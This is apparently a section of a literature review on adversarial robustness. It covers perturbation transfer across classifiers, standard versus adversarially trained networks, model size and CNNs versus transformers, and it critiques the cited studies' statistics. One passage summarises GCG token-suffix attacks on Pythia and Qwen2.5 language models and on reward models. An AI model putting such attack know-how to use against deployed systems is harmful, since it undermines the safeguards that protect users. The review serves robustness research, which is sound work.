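If a perturbation made on one network also fools a very different classifier, the two probably share a weakness, which suggests that the source is the images or the task rather than a particular architecture. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that use handcrafted features instead of learning their own. These features were histograms of oriented gradients, which divide a picture into cells and count the directions of the edges in each.

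The perturbations, limited to a budget of 4/255, came from VGG16, a convolutional network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Hsain and colleagues report that all the classifiers lost accuracy and conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems. However, they measured the drop in accuracy on the classifiers' training images. The table also lists each classifier's accuracy on clean images held out during cross-validation.

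| Classifier on edge histograms | Clean training images | Clean held-out images | Training images after FGSM | Training images after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The kernel machine seems to lose the most accuracy, but FGSM only brings it down to roughly its accuracy on clean images outside its training set. It had memorised many training images, and almost any change to them might have made it misclassify them. The linear machine gives better evidence of transfer, because it was about equally accurate on training images and new ones and still lost 14.6 percentage points.

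Even that loss might not be specific to adversarial perturbations, since Hsain and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size. FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to VGG16. A simpler possible explanation is that FGSM disturbs the edges more, because it changes every pixel by the full budget while PGD changes some pixels by less.

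The reported size of the perturbations is also inconsistent. Hsain and colleagues give a mean cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images at 8/255. A change that small should leave the similarity above 0.99 for a picture of ordinary brightness, so either the similarity or the perturbations differ from what the description implies. The study makes it plausible that learned and handcrafted systems share a weakness in edge information, but it is weak evidence that their vulnerability has the same cause.

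### Transfer between standard and adversarially trained networks

*Defense That Attacks* gives firmer evidence about transfer between learned networks. It includes 36 architectures, but its transfer experiment tested attacks from only four small source networks on eight larger targets, using a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. The attacks perturbed 2,000 ImageNet images with a large ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

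| Perturbations made on | Standard-trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No network (clean images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard-trained networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Against standard-trained targets, adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained version of the source network did more damage than those made on its standard-trained version in 27 of the 32 pairings. *Defense That Attacks* attributes this to adversarial training favouring object parts that many networks recognise, while standard training also picks up fine textures that are more specific to one model. Example heat maps for DenseNet121 fit this account, but they cover too few cases to establish it.

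In one of the five exceptions, perturbations made on the standard DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of the larger, standard-trained DenseNet201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for perturbations from the adversarially trained DenseNet121. Perturbations from the standard version also transferred better from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 and from a small vision transformer to a larger one. Similar architectures evidently learn similar fragile patterns under standard training, as an account based on shared feature geometry would also predict.

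Yet different families of network share some of the weakness. Perturbations made on the standard DenseNet121, a convolutional network, lowered a standard vision transformer's accuracy from 83.8% to 53.1%. Some of the cause must therefore lie in something the two kinds of network share, such as their training images and their task. The test used a budget of 16/255, so this conclusion holds only for large perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found that many of the smallest successful perturbations exploit peculiarities of a single network, and a transfer test at a large budget would miss those.

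The results do not show that adversarial training creates the shared weakness. An attack on a robust network must make broad changes to succeed, and such changes are likely to affect any network that recognises the same objects. The standard and robust versions also differed in more than whether they were trained on adversarial examples, because the standard weights were downloaded pretrained and the robust ones came from a separate training procedure.

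### Model size

Larger models are usually more accurate, and if adversarial vulnerability were simply due to a lack of capacity, they should also be harder to fool. Language models are good for testing this because developers release families of models that differ mainly in size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families to classify text, without any adversarial training. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same public text dataset.

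The main attack, called GCG, appends ten tokens (words or word fragments) to the text and uses the gradient to choose replacements for them that push the model towards the wrong answer. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a large model's higher accuracy would not make it look more robust. They also adjusted the strength of the attack to each task to avoid floor effects.

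On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to identify the longer of two words. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models did somewhat better on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

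Larger models can therefore be less vulnerable, but this depends on the task. Increasing the attacker's computation had a much steadier effect, raising the success rate smoothly for models of every size. Larger Pythia models generally needed more attack steps to reach a given success rate, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. In a separate test with harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust, but those models had received safety training.

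Reward models, which score the answers of other language models, also show no consistent pattern. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and no known adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as size increased.

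In vision, the evidence leans towards larger models being more robust. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that adding parameters kept improving robustness after clean accuracy had stopped rising. Zimmerli and colleagues associated a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4% reduction in attack success, though not under small, norm-limited perturbations. This effect was much larger than that of more training data. No study here shows that size alone makes an undefended model robust.

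### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found that a vision transformer and a convolutional network of similar size and accuracy were about equally robust to small perturbations and to adversarial patches when both were trained with the transformer's recipe. The transformer, DeiT-S, has about 22 million parameters and 76.8% ImageNet accuracy, and the convolutional network, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters and 76.9% accuracy. Early comparisons had suggested that transformers resist attacks better, but they often compared a large transformer with a small convolutional network. The small-perturbation result is only indirect evidence about undefended networks, because the matched recipes included adversarial training.

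*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Mo and colleagues, who found that with standard training, transformers do not necessarily outperform convolutional networks under attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Stevinson and colleagues, reports the link between crowded class directions and the form of attacks in MLP-Mixer as well as in transformers. MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention to combine information across an image.

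Two networks with the same architecture and the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 and Swin, a vision transformer, in different ways and adjusted the amount of data until each pair had nearly equal accuracy. They then counted how many PGD attack steps, on average, left the image correctly classified. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

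| Comparison at matched clean accuracy | ResNet-18 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on more images | 3.58 steps | 3.22 steps |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on fewer images | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Trained on many images of low estimated value | 3.85 | 0.70 |
| Trained on fewer images of high estimated value | 1.33 | 0.18 |

In both architectures, the network that needed less task-specific data was easier to fool. The cause could be the pretraining, the choice of images or their number, because Liu and colleagues had to vary the amount of data to match the accuracies. Trained from scratch, ResNet-18 and Swin lasted about equally long, but after pretraining they differed by a factor of nine. A comparison of finished models from the two families could therefore show a large gap or almost none, depending on how their developers trained them.
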